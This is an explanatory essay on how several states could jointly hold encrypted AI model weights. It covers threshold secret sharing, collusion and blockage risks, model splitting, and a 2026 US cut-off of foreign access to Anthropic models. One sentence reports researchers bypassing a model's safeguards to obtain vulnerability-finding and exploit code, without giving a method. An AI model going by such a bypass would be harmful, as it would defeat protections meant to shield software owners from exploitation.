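# Choosing quorum thresholds for the multinational custody of AI model weights

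## How a shared key to model weights works, and what the threshold decides

Multinational custody of AI model weights is a proposed arrangement in which several states jointly hold an encrypted AI model that no single state can decrypt. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model, copy it, or retrain it to remove its safeguards. A government with the only copy of a very capable model therefore alone has the power it provides, and its allies can rely only on that government's promises about how it will use that power.

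Encryption partly solves this problem. The states encrypt the weights, split the decryption key into n pieces, and give each participant one piece, called a key share. They choose a number m so that any m participants can decrypt the weights together, but fewer than m cannot. This rule is called an m-of-n threshold, and a state that holds a share (or the office acting for it) is called a key-holder.

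Choosing m is difficult because a larger m makes it harder for a group of states to release the weights against the wishes of the others, but it also lets fewer states deny access to everyone by refusing to decrypt. William MacAskill's note for Forethought, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), proposes that nine founding states share control of the weights and that two-thirds of them, or six, must agree before anyone can decrypt them.

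### Why the states share a key and leave the weights whole

Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which are roughly the same thing as weights. They take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter and 5.6 terabytes at two. The key that encrypts a file of that size can be 256 bits long, or 32 bytes.

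The states could in principle split the weights themselves into shares. The method in *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) works on any data, but each share is about as long as the original. For a model the size of Kimi K3, each of nine states would have to store its own 2.8-terabyte share, and six of them would have to combine nearly 17 terabytes each time they reconstructed the weights. If the states instead encrypt the weights and share only the key, they exchange a few dozen bytes, and the encrypted file can be copied to any number of places, including ones that nobody trusts.

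The key itself still has to be protected. Shamir pointed out that encrypting it under a second key only moves the problem, since somebody must then hold the second key. A key kept in a single vault can be lost for good through one accident or act of sabotage, while copying it into several vaults gives a thief more places to try.

Padlocks can also enforce a threshold, but they require far more keys than Shamir's mathematical method. Shamir took up a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. This takes 462 padlocks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. Every group of five must lack the key to some lock, and any sixth person who joins them must have it, so each possible group of five needs its own lock. By the same reasoning, nine states with a threshold of six would need 126 locks and 56 keys per state, whereas under Shamir's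 method each state holds one number.

### Shamir's scheme by hand

The method rests on the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point does not. Take a key of 5, and suppose that any two of three states should be able to recover it. The dealer, meaning whoever sets up the scheme, picks a random slope, say 3, and writes

f(x) = 5 + 3x (mod 11)

where "mod 11" means that the numbers wrap round to 0 after 10, as hours do on a clock. The key is the value of the line at x = 0. State 1 receives f(1) = 8. State 2 receives f(2) = 11, which wraps round to 0. State 3 receives f(3) = 14, which wraps round to 3.

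Any two states can now recover the key by drawing the line through their points and reading off its value at zero:

- States 1 and 2 hold 8 and 0. The slope is 0 − 8 = −8, which is 3 mod 11, and 8 − 3 = 5.
- States 1 and 3 hold 8 and 3. Over two steps the line changes by 3 − 8 = −5, which is 6 mod 11, so the slope is 3 and again 8 − 3 = 5.
- States 2 and 3 hold 0 and 3. The slope is 3, and going back two steps from 0 gives −6, which is 5 mod 11.

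One state alone learns nothing about the key. State 1 knows that the line passes through 8 at x = 1. If the key were 0, the slope would be 8; if the key were 1, the slope would be 7; and so on, with exactly one slope for each of the eleven possible keys. The dealer chose the slope at random, so every key remains equally likely. More computing power does not help State 1, because its share contains no information about the key. Ordinary encryption gives a weaker guarantee, because it relies on a calculation taking too long to finish.

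For a threshold of m, the dealer uses a polynomial of degree m − 1, because it takes m points to determine one. Brandão, Davidson and colleagues (2019) work through a three-of-five example in *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a bulletin of the US standards agency NIST, using the parabola 6 + 9x + 8x², also mod 11. A six-of-nine scheme would use a polynomial of degree five. For a 256-bit key, the modulus would need to be a prime of about 78 digits, but the steps would be the same.

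### Decrypting without rebuilding the key

So far the scheme protects the key only while nobody is using it. To use it, six states would have to send their shares to one machine, which would rebuild the key and decrypt the weights. Whoever controls that machine can keep a copy of the key and decrypt the weights again without anyone's agreement. Shamir's example was a company whose cheque-signing device rebuilds the key from three executives' cards and destroys it after each signature. Executives can perhaps agree to trust such a device, but nine governments may not, because some of them joined the scheme out of distrust for another member.

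Threshold decryption removes the need for such a machine. For each decryption, each key-holder uses its key share to compute a partial result, called a decryption share, and these partial results combine into the output. As Brandão and colleagues describe it, the parties never reveal their key shares to one another, and the key never exists in one place.

The numbers above can illustrate this with ElGamal encryption, a standard public-key method. Arithmetic is now mod 23, with 2 as the base, because the powers of 2 mod 23 repeat every eleven steps, which matches the mod 11 shares. The secret key is still 5, and anyone may know the public number 2⁵ = 32, which is 9 mod 23. To encrypt a message, the sender picks a random number, say 4, publishes 2⁴ = 16, and uses 9⁴, which is 6 mod 23, as a mask to hide the message. A person with the whole key could find the mask by computing 16⁵, which is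 also 6 mod 23.

States 1 and 2 can find the mask without reconstructing the key. State 1, whose share is 8, announces 16⁸ mod 23, which is 12. State 2, whose share is 0, announces 16⁰ = 1. In the first scheme, twice State 1's share minus State 2's share gives the key (2 × 8 − 0 = 16, which is 5 mod 11). Here the shares are exponents, so the states square the first number and divide by the second. The result is 144, or 6 mod 23, which is the mask, and neither state has disclosed its share. With numbers this small, an onlooker could recover State 1's share from 12 by trying all eleven possibilities, but at real sizes that search is infeasible.

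In a custody scheme, the "message" would be the 32-byte key that encrypts the weights, and the states would share a second, longer-lived key that encrypts the first. This lets them decrypt one model without exposing the next. But once six of the nine states agree to decrypt a model, its weights exist in readable form on somebody's hardware, and the states would not get them back even if all nine later changed their minds.

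In Shamir's version the dealer sees the whole key, so a dealer from one government could keep it. Brandão and colleagues note that the parties can instead generate the key jointly, so that it is never in one place, even during setup. A state could also contribute a false share. If State 2 reported 1 instead of 0 when the two states rebuilt the key, the recipe would give 15, or 4 mod 11, which is the wrong key, and the sum would not identify State 2 as the source of the error. From here on, "withholding" therefore means any failure to contribute a valid decryption share, whether because of refusal, loss or an outage.

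### Releasing coalitions, blocking coalitions and the constraint on m

A releasing coalition is a group of at least m states, which can decrypt the weights even if the others object. A blocking coalition is a group large enough to prevent decryption by withholding its shares. If b states withhold, the remaining n − b cannot decrypt when n − b is less than m, so a blocking coalition needs at least n − m + 1 states. In the six-of-nine example, it takes six states to decrypt the weights and four to block decryption.

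Now suppose the designers want the scheme to survive f colluders, who pool their shares to decrypt without permission, and b withholders. The colluders fail only if there are fewer of them than the threshold, which means m ≥ f + 1. The remaining states can still decrypt only if enough of them are left, which means m ≤ n − b. Putting the two together:

f + 1 ≤ m ≤ n − b

A threshold that satisfies both conditions exists only if f + b ≤ n − 1. With nine states, the numbers of colluders and withholders that the scheme can withstand therefore add up to eight, and m sets the split. A six-of-nine scheme withstands five colluders and three withholders. No threshold protects against five colluders and four withholders, because m would have to be at least 6 and at most 5, and no cryptographic refinement of the scheme will change that.

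For groups unsure which threshold to choose, Shamir suggested setting n = 2m − 1, where n is the number of holders and m is the threshold. With nine holders, the threshold is five, so the key can still be recovered after any four pieces are lost, and it stays secret even if another four are stolen. He also wrote that threshold schemes suit a group of "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", because the choice of numbers can let a large enough majority act and a large enough minority block it.

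This algebra does not determine how many key holders to expect to collude or withhold their shares, or which of the two failures is worse. Proposals for thresholds differ mostly in their answers to these two questions.

### The six-of-nine proposal

MacAskill's note covers the custody of weights as one part of a design for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. The project's founding members would be the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries that the semiconductor supply chain depends on (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). MacAskill leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to improve the chances that China will join as an ordinary member.

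The project is modelled on Intelsat, the treaty organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began in 1964 with 60.1% of Intelsat's votes, but important decisions also needed some allied votes. In MacAskill's design, votes follow equity, and the United States holds 52% while the other eight founders together hold 15%. Most questions need only a simple majority, so the United States can decide them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least two-thirds of the founding members.

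In the main text of the Forethought note, major decisions are those about the AI's fundamental rules, releases of model weights, and deployment. The draft treaty in its appendix adds others, including the choice of the company that develops the AI, the transfer of intellectual property, the exclusion of would-be members, and amendments to the treaty. It requires only two-thirds of the votes, with no count of founders.

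The rule for the key is separate. "If technically feasible", the project encrypts the weights and distributes parts to each founder, and decryption needs two-thirds of the founders. The wording doesn't specify whether these are parts of the weights or of the key, but a footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the note, gives Shamir's secret sharing as an example, which fits the key better. The draft treaty has no clause on keys. Votes on releasing weights are weighted by equity, while decryption depends on the number of states that agree, so the two can have different outcomes.

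MacAskill says the encryption is meant to guard against defection by the United States, for example if it took full control of the data centres after creating AGI. The worry is practical because half of the project's computing capacity would be on American soil. He gives no argument for two-thirds in particular, and the stated purpose doesn't require it, since a threshold of two would already stop the United States from decrypting alone. With a threshold of six, it would need five of the other eight founders, which makes sense if the fear extends to an American-led group.

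MacAskill describes the note as closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications, does not plan to pursue the research further, and expects to be wrong on many specifics. In a footnote to the Forethought newsletter edition, he adds that he has become more hesitant about whether an international AGI project is desirable, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve the problem of aligning AI with human intentions. The proposal is still useful to reason with because it gives a specific list of states and a number.

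### Whether any such arrangement exists

As of early October 2026, no group of states appears to have announced that it holds a model's weights under a shared key. Close allies could keep such an arrangement secret, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that intelligence agencies have none. It is better evidence that none exists under a treaty or a public body.

The closest working system is commercial. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads inside hardware-isolated environments, released an open standard named Weight Custody Manifest. The weights stay encrypted until the receiving machine proves cryptographically that it meets conditions set by the model's builder, and a key broker then releases the decryption key (Help Net Security, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, 2026). The builder alone sets the conditions, so the standard has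 no quorum. It is also a developer preview, and its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence and a placeholder key.

Research on joint control by several parties was still at an early stage when Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) surveyed it in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*. They describe "shared model governance", in which training or running a model requires the agreement of all parties, and ask for proofs of concept for each way of achieving it. One way is to run the model while it stays encrypted, which makes it about a hundred times slower. A scheme that requires a quorum only to decrypt a stored file is easier to build and avoids this slowdown, because the model runs at normal speed once the quorum has agreed, but it gives the parties less control.

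Standards for the underlying cryptography are still in development. NIST has issued its first call for multi-party threshold schemes and is collecting submissions, which will first be previewed at a 2026 workshop. A government cannot yet buy a six-of-nine system from a list of approved products.

Other proposals do without a quorum. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers transferring the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each participating country, if information systems are secure enough. No state could then cut off the rest, but each participant could use or leak the model on its own, as with a threshold of one.

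### What each step in the threshold costs

Suppose nine states hold one share each, and any m shares can decrypt the weights. Assume that each state independently has a 10% chance of joining a group that wants to release the weights improperly, and a 10% chance of withholding its share when the rest want to decrypt. Nobody has measured either probability, and 10% is only a round figure. The chance of an improper release is then the chance that at least m states collude, and the chance of a blockage is the chance that at least 10 − m withhold.

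| Threshold m (of 9) | States needed to release | States needed to block | Chance of improper release | Chance of blockage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.089% | 0.089% |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.0064% | 0.83% |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | 0.0003% | 5.3% |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | under 0.00001% | 22.5% |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | under 0.00001% | 61.3% |

At m = 5 the two risks are equal because releasing the weights and blocking access each take five states. Each further increase in m lowers the chance of release by fewer percentage points than the last and raises the chance of blockage by more. Going from six to seven lowers the chance of release by about 0.006 percentage points and raises the chance of blockage by about 4.5 points. Requiring all nine states would leave the weights inaccessible more often than not.

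Under the table's assumptions, raising the threshold from five to six increases the probability of a blocked decryption by nine times as much as it reduces the probability of an improper release, so it is worthwhile only if a release is more than nine times as bad as a blockage. The ratio is 729 for going from six to seven and about 59,000 for going from seven to eight. Six is therefore the right choice for anyone who thinks a release is between nine and 729 times as bad as a blockage.

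That range is wide, which is mildly reassuring for the six-of-nine proposal. But someone who regards a release as an existential catastrophe and a blockage as a few weeks' delay might well put the ratio above 729. The ratios also depend on their assumptions, and the release column in particular assumes that states act independently. The chance that six states collude is tiny only under that assumption, and allied governments often act together.

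### The copy that the threshold binds

These figures apply only to the escrowed copy of the weights, which is encrypted with a key the states share. Training ordinarily produces the weights in plaintext (unencrypted) on the developer's machines. A developer that keeps the plaintext can run, copy or sell the model without asking any key-holder, whatever the threshold m is.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes mechanisms that could pause AI training worldwide, also notes that locking a model until an oversight body grants a key does not stop the laboratory that trained it from misusing it internally. Locking does limit theft and premature release, and the paper mentions joint decryption by several parties as a more advanced form.

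This matters a good deal for MacAskill's project, which would contract development out to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all American or American-owned. He fears that the US government would defect by seizing the data centres after AGI arrives. If the data centres held plaintext weights, the government would not need the escrowed copy. The threshold would restrain it only if the project encrypted the weights as they were produced and kept the plaintext inside hardware that the host country could not open. The other founders would also need some assurance that no stray copy had survived, which would be hard to provide because inspectors cannot directly verify that every other copy has been deleted.

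Running the model raises the same difficulty as training it. Unless the project accepts the slowdown from computing on encrypted data, the chips must hold the weights in readable form, so the secrecy of the weights depends on the chips. According to Help Net Security, OPAQUE itself points to documented physical attacks on confidential-computing hardware. An attacker who extracts a key from a chip can produce signatures as valid as authorised ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against well-resourced states, and that most of the verification methods they reviewed needed years of research before use.

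## The case for a high threshold: no small group can release the weights

The argument for a high threshold is that nobody can undo a wrongful release, because copies are easy to make and nobody can prove that the last one is gone. If the states sharing the key wrongly refuse a release, they can change their minds later, because the encrypted file still exists. On this view, states that don't yet know how dangerous a model is should prefer the mistake they can correct.

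A second reason for a high threshold is consent. In the six-of-nine example, six founders can decrypt the weights over the objections of the other three, who helped pay for the model and might have it used against them. Any six founders are enough, so even the United States could be one of the three. Under nine-of-nine, the founders can decrypt the weights only if all of them agree, so a state that joined because it distrusts another member does not have to guess how many of the others would side with that member.

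A high threshold also forces foreign spies to steal more key shares. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that stopping a motivated state from stealing weights may be impossible without government help. Suppose an intelligence service has a 30% chance of obtaining any given state's key share, independently of the rest. It would collect at least five of the nine about 10% of the time, at least six about 2.5% of the time, and all nine about once in 50,000 attempts.

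Those figures are based on the assumption that the nine governments protect their shares in different ways. *REACTIVE*, a paper by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira on the trustees who hold decryption keys in electronic elections, reports that trustees typically all use identical software and that many just press the buttons an administrator tells them to press. If nine governments bought the same key-management product, one flaw in it could expose every share, whatever the threshold.

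Unanimity is also easier to set up. Each party picks its own secret number and publishes the matching public number, and anyone can multiply the public numbers into a joint key. No party has to send a secret to another, and Benaloh and colleagues say that the code fits in a dozen lines. Any lower threshold requires the parties to exchange secret shares over private channels, usually in several rounds, and designers can get this wrong. The paper shows that one published election protocol is insecure when there are too few honest parties to reconstruct a dishonest party's secret. In a six-of-nine scheme, that happens with five or fewer honest states, so four dishonest states could rig the setup and learn a key that should take six states to use. The fix is for each party to prove that it knows the secret behind what it publishes, which the simple scheme also requires.

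### Who defends unanimity

Nobody appears to have argued at length for unanimous national custody of model weights. The idea comes mostly from technical research on shared model governance, which requires unanimity by definition. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind paper, examines whether two or more parties can train a model together so that each must consent to every pass through it, in training and in use. Reuel and colleagues use the same definition and suggest that state-backed institutes from different countries might want such an arrangement.

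According to *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023), contributors who pooled their data, computing power or staff may want joint control of the model to make sure they get a share of the profits. A company might also share control with an outside body to prove that it is complying with a law, since the outside body would then know how and when anyone used the model.

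This supports nine-of-nine less than it seems to, because Martic and colleagues describe two parties, Alice and Bob, who can share control only if both must agree. Nine states could instead choose any threshold from two to eight, and the two-party case gives no reason to reject those options.

Research describes a stronger form of control than a quorum over the key, called shared model governance. States need a quorum over the key only once, to decrypt the weights, whereas shared model governance requires every party to take part in every use, and no party ever holds all the weights. Researchers have mainly tried to achieve this by splitting the model itself and by computing on secret shares.

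### Splitting the model

In model splitting, each party holds some of the model's layers. Alice might hold the first layer and Bob the rest. Alice runs an input through her layer and sends the result to Bob, who finishes the calculation. In training, Bob also sends back the corrections that Alice needs to update her layer. Neither can run the model alone, and the method adds little computation.

The weakness is that either party can try to retrain the part it lacks. Martic and colleagues tested this by training a model, wiping one layer, and measuring how much more training restored its original performance. On two image-recognition networks, full recovery took about 40% as much training as the original, and partial recovery often took much less. The number of parameters in the missing layer made little difference. Game-playing agents were harder to repair, but much easier when the retrainer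 had a store of the trained agent's past experience. The researchers tried only a few retraining methods and thought much faster ones probably exist, so 40% is closer to an upper limit on the protection than an estimate of it.

If that result carried over to nine states and a modern model, which nobody has shown, splitting would produce a soft form of unanimity, in which eight states could go ahead without the ninth by paying for a partial retraining. This has some advantage for supporters of high thresholds. If a layer were accidentally lost, the group could pay for retraining, whereas losing one share of a nine-of-nine key makes the whole encrypted file useless.

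*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026), from the company Pluralis Research, describes a defence against a participant who collects a model's pieces one at a time by leaving a network and rejoining it under new names. At regular intervals, one participant multiplies its weights by a random matrix and its neighbour multiplies its own by the inverse. The matrices cancel out, so the model behaves as before, but pieces copied at different times no longer fit together. Doing this every 30 seconds added 3% to the model's running time. Fine-tuning mismatched pieces until they worked took at least 60% of the training data needed to start from scratch.

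The tests used models of roughly half a billion and one billion parameters. The design also assumes that an attacker controls only a small fraction of the machines. That assumption suits a large network of volunteers, but a coalition of eight founding states would control most of the machines.

### Computing on shares

Secure multi-party computation gives a cryptographic guarantee instead of an economic one. The parties split every weight into shares and calculate with the shares, without ever reassembling the weight.

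A dealer, again working mod 11, splits a weight of 7 into three random numbers that add up to 7, say 4, 8 and 6 (the sum, 18, is 7 mod 11), and gives one to each of three states. To multiply the weight by an input of 3, each state multiplies its own number by 3, which gives 1, 2 and 7 mod 11. These add up to 10, and 7 × 3 = 21 is also 10 mod 11. No state has learned the weight, and if one state withholds its result, the other two learn nothing about the answer.

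Other steps are slower because the states must exchange messages to multiply two hidden numbers or to apply the non-linear functions inside each layer. A language model needs a great many of these steps for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), the first system to run a 7-billion-parameter model this way, with three parties, took about five minutes per token.

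Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems that run models on secret shares, on encrypted data, or on a mixture of the two. Since 2024, the largest model that any of these systems has run under full cryptographic protection has had 13 billion parameters. Kimi K3 is more than 200 times that size. For a model of 70 billion parameters, Das and colleagues projected between two minutes and several hours per token, compared with tens of milliseconds in normal use. This slowdown of a thousand to a hundred thousand times is far greater than the hundredfold figure that Reuel and colleagues took from earlier work. The two-minute projection also leaves out the preparation, which involves moving about 1.4 terabytes of key material.

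Nine governments that distrust one another would also need protection against a member that cheats, but 55 of the 62 systems assume that every party follows the protocol and only tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. Adding that protection increases the overhead further. Inference also slows as more parties take part. In *Federated Inference* (2026), going from two parties to five raised the time for one calculation from under a second to several seconds, on very small neural networks and before any network delay. Methods that reduce the overhead by splitting or shuffling a model without cryptography have not held up well. Das and colleagues reported severe attacks on such schemes this year, including one that recovered the weights.

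Reuel and colleagues also suggest running a jointly controlled model inside secure enclaves on chips, but they call the idea hypothetical for now, and it would be only as safe as the chips. A nine-state project could therefore require every member's consent to decrypt a stored file today, but could not practically require it for each use of a frontier model.

### The election that needed every key

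The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), an academic body, has already tried requiring unanimity for decryption and had to abandon it. In 2025 it held an online election for seven posts using a voting system called Helios. Three trustees each held a key, and Helios could produce the result only if all three supplied their decryption shares. According to the association's announcement, all three keys were required so that no two trustees could collude to learn the outcome or read individual votes. Gutmann (2025) reposted the announcement to a cryptography mailing list in *When your security is too secure*. According to *WTF*, a heise online news report, the association seems to have thought collusion a much bigger risk than locking itself out.

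Then one trustee irretrievably lost their key, in what the announcement calls "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The other two could not proceed without it, so the association had to void a month of voting and start the election again. The trustee resigned.

Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, reports that the association lowered the threshold to two of three for the rerun. The association also promised a written procedure for handling keys. A reader of Schneier's post asked whether two trustees could now collude, and they could. The association gave up the protection against two colluders that it had designed the scheme to provide, so that the election could survive one lost key. It had to choose because a scheme with three trustees can withstand at most two colluders and missing keys combined. With a fourth trustee and a threshold of three,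 the scheme would have withstood two colluders and one lost key.

No hostile party was involved, whereas the usual worry about unanimity is that a member will refuse on purpose. This is only one case, and governments presumably look after keys better than academic volunteers do. But a nine-state scheme has three times as many keys to lose. If each state had a 1% chance per year of losing its share by accident and kept no backup, a nine-of-nine scheme would have an 8.6% chance of failing each year, and about 60% over ten years.

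The election also weakens the claim that a delay can always be ended. The IACR could ask its members to vote again, but if one state loses its share of a nine-of-nine key, the other eight cannot replace it and the encrypted weights are permanently lost. Unless another copy exists, the states would have to train the model again. In the Forethought note, MacAskill projects that on current trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Under six-of-nine, the remaining states could still decrypt the weights with their own shares, and could issue a new set to restore the margin against further losses.

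### Backups

The association could arguably have kept its threshold and made backups instead. Benaloh and colleagues accept that spare copies protect against loss, but they share Shamir's worry that each copy could be stolen.

That objection is strongest against a single key, where one stolen copy opens everything. Under unanimity, a thief who steals one state's backup still needs a key from every other state, so Benaloh and colleagues say that backups may be less sensitive. Suppose a thief has a 10% chance of stealing any given copy, independently. If each state keeps two copies, the chance of stealing at least one of them rises from 10% to 19%. The chance of succeeding against all nine states is then about one in three million, up from one in a billion without backups. On these assumptions, a unanimous scheme with backups is still much more secure against theft than a six-of-nine scheme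 without them, where the thief's chance is about one in 16,000.

Backup copies of keys can lower the number of states needed to release the weights. Benaloh and colleagues describe three trustees sitting around a table, each giving a copy of their key to the person on their left. Any two of them then hold all three keys, so a three-of-three scheme becomes two-of-three. The same arrangement works worse with nine states. Five states could hold all nine keys if only one pair of them were neighbours, yet any two neighbours could still block release by withholding the key that only they hold. An ordinary six-of-nine scheme is better on both counts, because it takes six states to release the weights and four to block release.

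A supporter of unanimity should therefore want each state to keep a spare copy of its share in a separate place, under separate guards. The spare protects against accidents but not against refusal, because a state that refuses to use its share will also refuse to use the spare.

### How much worse a release must be

Let R be the harm done by an improper release and D the harm done by a blocked decryption. The expected cost of a threshold is the chance of release times R, plus the chance of blockage times D. Suppose that six-of-nine carries a 2% chance of release and a 1% chance of blockage over the life of the project, and that nine-of-nine carries a 0.1% chance of release and a 30% chance of blockage. These figures are invented, but they show how the sum works:

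- Six-of-nine costs 0.02R + 0.01D.
- Nine-of-nine costs 0.001R + 0.30D.

Nine-of-nine has the lower expected harm when 0.019R is more than 0.29D, that is, when a release is more than about 15 times as bad as a blockage. Many people who worry about advanced AI would readily agree that it is.

The result depends heavily on the 2%. In the earlier table for independent states, where six colluders are very rare, the last step from eight to nine is worthwhile only if a release is nearly five million times as bad as a blockage. So the advocate must believe that a release would be terrible, that there is a real chance six or more founders would go wrong together, and that at least one of the remaining states would hold out.

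They must also believe that D is small. MacAskill's note gives this some support, since he thinks the ability to pause AI development for even a few months could be hugely valuable, and a blocked decryption might sometimes amount to such a pause. But he has in mind a project with at least a short-term monopoly on building AGI. If rivals are close behind, or if better models appear every few months, the states could lose most of the model's value to them in a year's delay.

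Even someone who accepts the case for a high threshold should probably choose eight of nine over nine of nine. If each state has a 5% chance of withholding its share, for whatever reason, nine-of-nine fails 37% of the time and eight-of-nine about 7% of the time. With eight-of-nine, losing one share would not destroy the weights, and no single state could demand payment for its cooperation. Eight states could overrule the ninth, which is a real loss to a state that joined to have a veto. But this adds very little to the risk of a release, because a conspiracy would still have to include all but one of the founders.

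## The case for a low threshold: no small group can cut off access

When a decryption is blocked, a state without its own frontier model can lose its only access to one, which is more serious than the delay that supporters of a high threshold describe. Such a state might contribute money, electricity or chips to a joint project in exchange for a promise of access. If the strongest member can break that promise whenever the two governments quarrel, the state is little better off than if it had bought a subscription from an American company.

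Supporters of a low threshold therefore ask what happens when the strongest member withholds its share and presses its allies to do the same. In the six-of-nine example, the United States could block decryption with the help of three other founders. With a threshold of five it would need four, and with a threshold of four it would need five.

Supporters of a low threshold can also argue that it improves safety, because a state that doesn't trust the promise of access will look for a model elsewhere, and the project's quorum can't control that model. A commentary in War on the Rocks warns that every unpredictable pause in American access risks pushing governments and companies towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good. The project's weights would still be well guarded, but it would have fewer members. The argument is stronger when the alternative is a Chinese model, which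 already exists, than when it is a new national project, because few countries could build a frontier model alone.

### The June 2026 cut-off

The best evidence for this view comes from the summer of 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in critical software. Organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in health care, power and water, had access to Mythos before the cut-off, according to *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post.

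At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all use of both models by foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer but kept its other models running. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

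The legal basis was new. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access, even remotely. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

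The government acted after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, getting the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested could write the same code, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, and other explanations of the order circulated. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission.

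The order made no exception for allies. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, complained that the order banned Britain along with every other non-American on Earth. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*, citing the Financial Times, lists Germany, Japan, Australia and South Korea among the countries whose organisations had been using Mythos. All four are founders in the six-of-nine example.

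### Trusted partners, and how access returned

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. At the opening dinner, several delegations raised the cut-off with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. They discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to advanced American models.

French President Emmanuel Macron argued that broader access was in Washington's interest, since nobody would buy American AI that might stop working at any moment (Japan Today, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi raised the same worry. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI" (ABC News, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, 2026). Clubic reports that the G7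 summit ended without an agreement on trusted partners and that Washington rejected a request for a bilateral exemption.

Access returned in stages, starting with American organisations. On 26 June Lutnick signed a second letter that exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The phrase matched the one from the G7 talks, but these partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (The Business Times, 2026) counts more than 100 of them. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports Lutnick's statement that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Anthropic restored it worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

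Foreign users of Mythos 5 had to wait longer, though how much longer is unclear. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its international partners. *Trump puts allies on notice* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a repost of an Axios story, reports that a European Commission spokesman said on 1 July that the EU was looking forward to more intensive talks with Anthropic about getting Mythos. It also reports that Commerce kept the power to withdraw access again.

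The rules for the next case are also uncertain. The US administration has not published its framework for frontier models, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

The episode is good evidence that the strongest state may cut off its closest allies without warning, but weaker evidence for a low threshold. Any quorum of eight or fewer would have stopped one government from blocking decryption alone, so six-of-nine would have worked as well as five-of-nine. The difference matters only if other founders side with Washington, and in June the allied leaders who spoke publicly wanted access back. The order also began with a security complaint about one company, affected American customers too, and ended within three weeks. A long dispute aimed at one or two members might divide the others more.

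### What allies and their advocates ask for

Hardly any of the people who responded to the cut-off asked for a key quorum. The most developed proposal is in *Access is Not Safety*, a post from Uppsala University by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey. They argue that mid-sized economies such as Sweden face a choice between depending on foreign models and falling behind. They propose instead a multinational partnership in which such countries pool computing power, energy, talent and data to train their own frontier models. It would guarantee members access to those models and give them a say in how they are trained. The post has no voting rule or key threshold, so it leaves open whether a majority, or a single member, could suspend the guarantee.

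The governments at the G7 wanted assured supply. Under a trusted-partner scheme, American companies would keep the weights and Washington would decide who gets access, which is equivalent to a one-of-one quorum. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that partners should be included in controlling such technologies, so that standards are agreed rather than imposed. He was asking for consultation, but Washington could consult a partner and still cut off its access.

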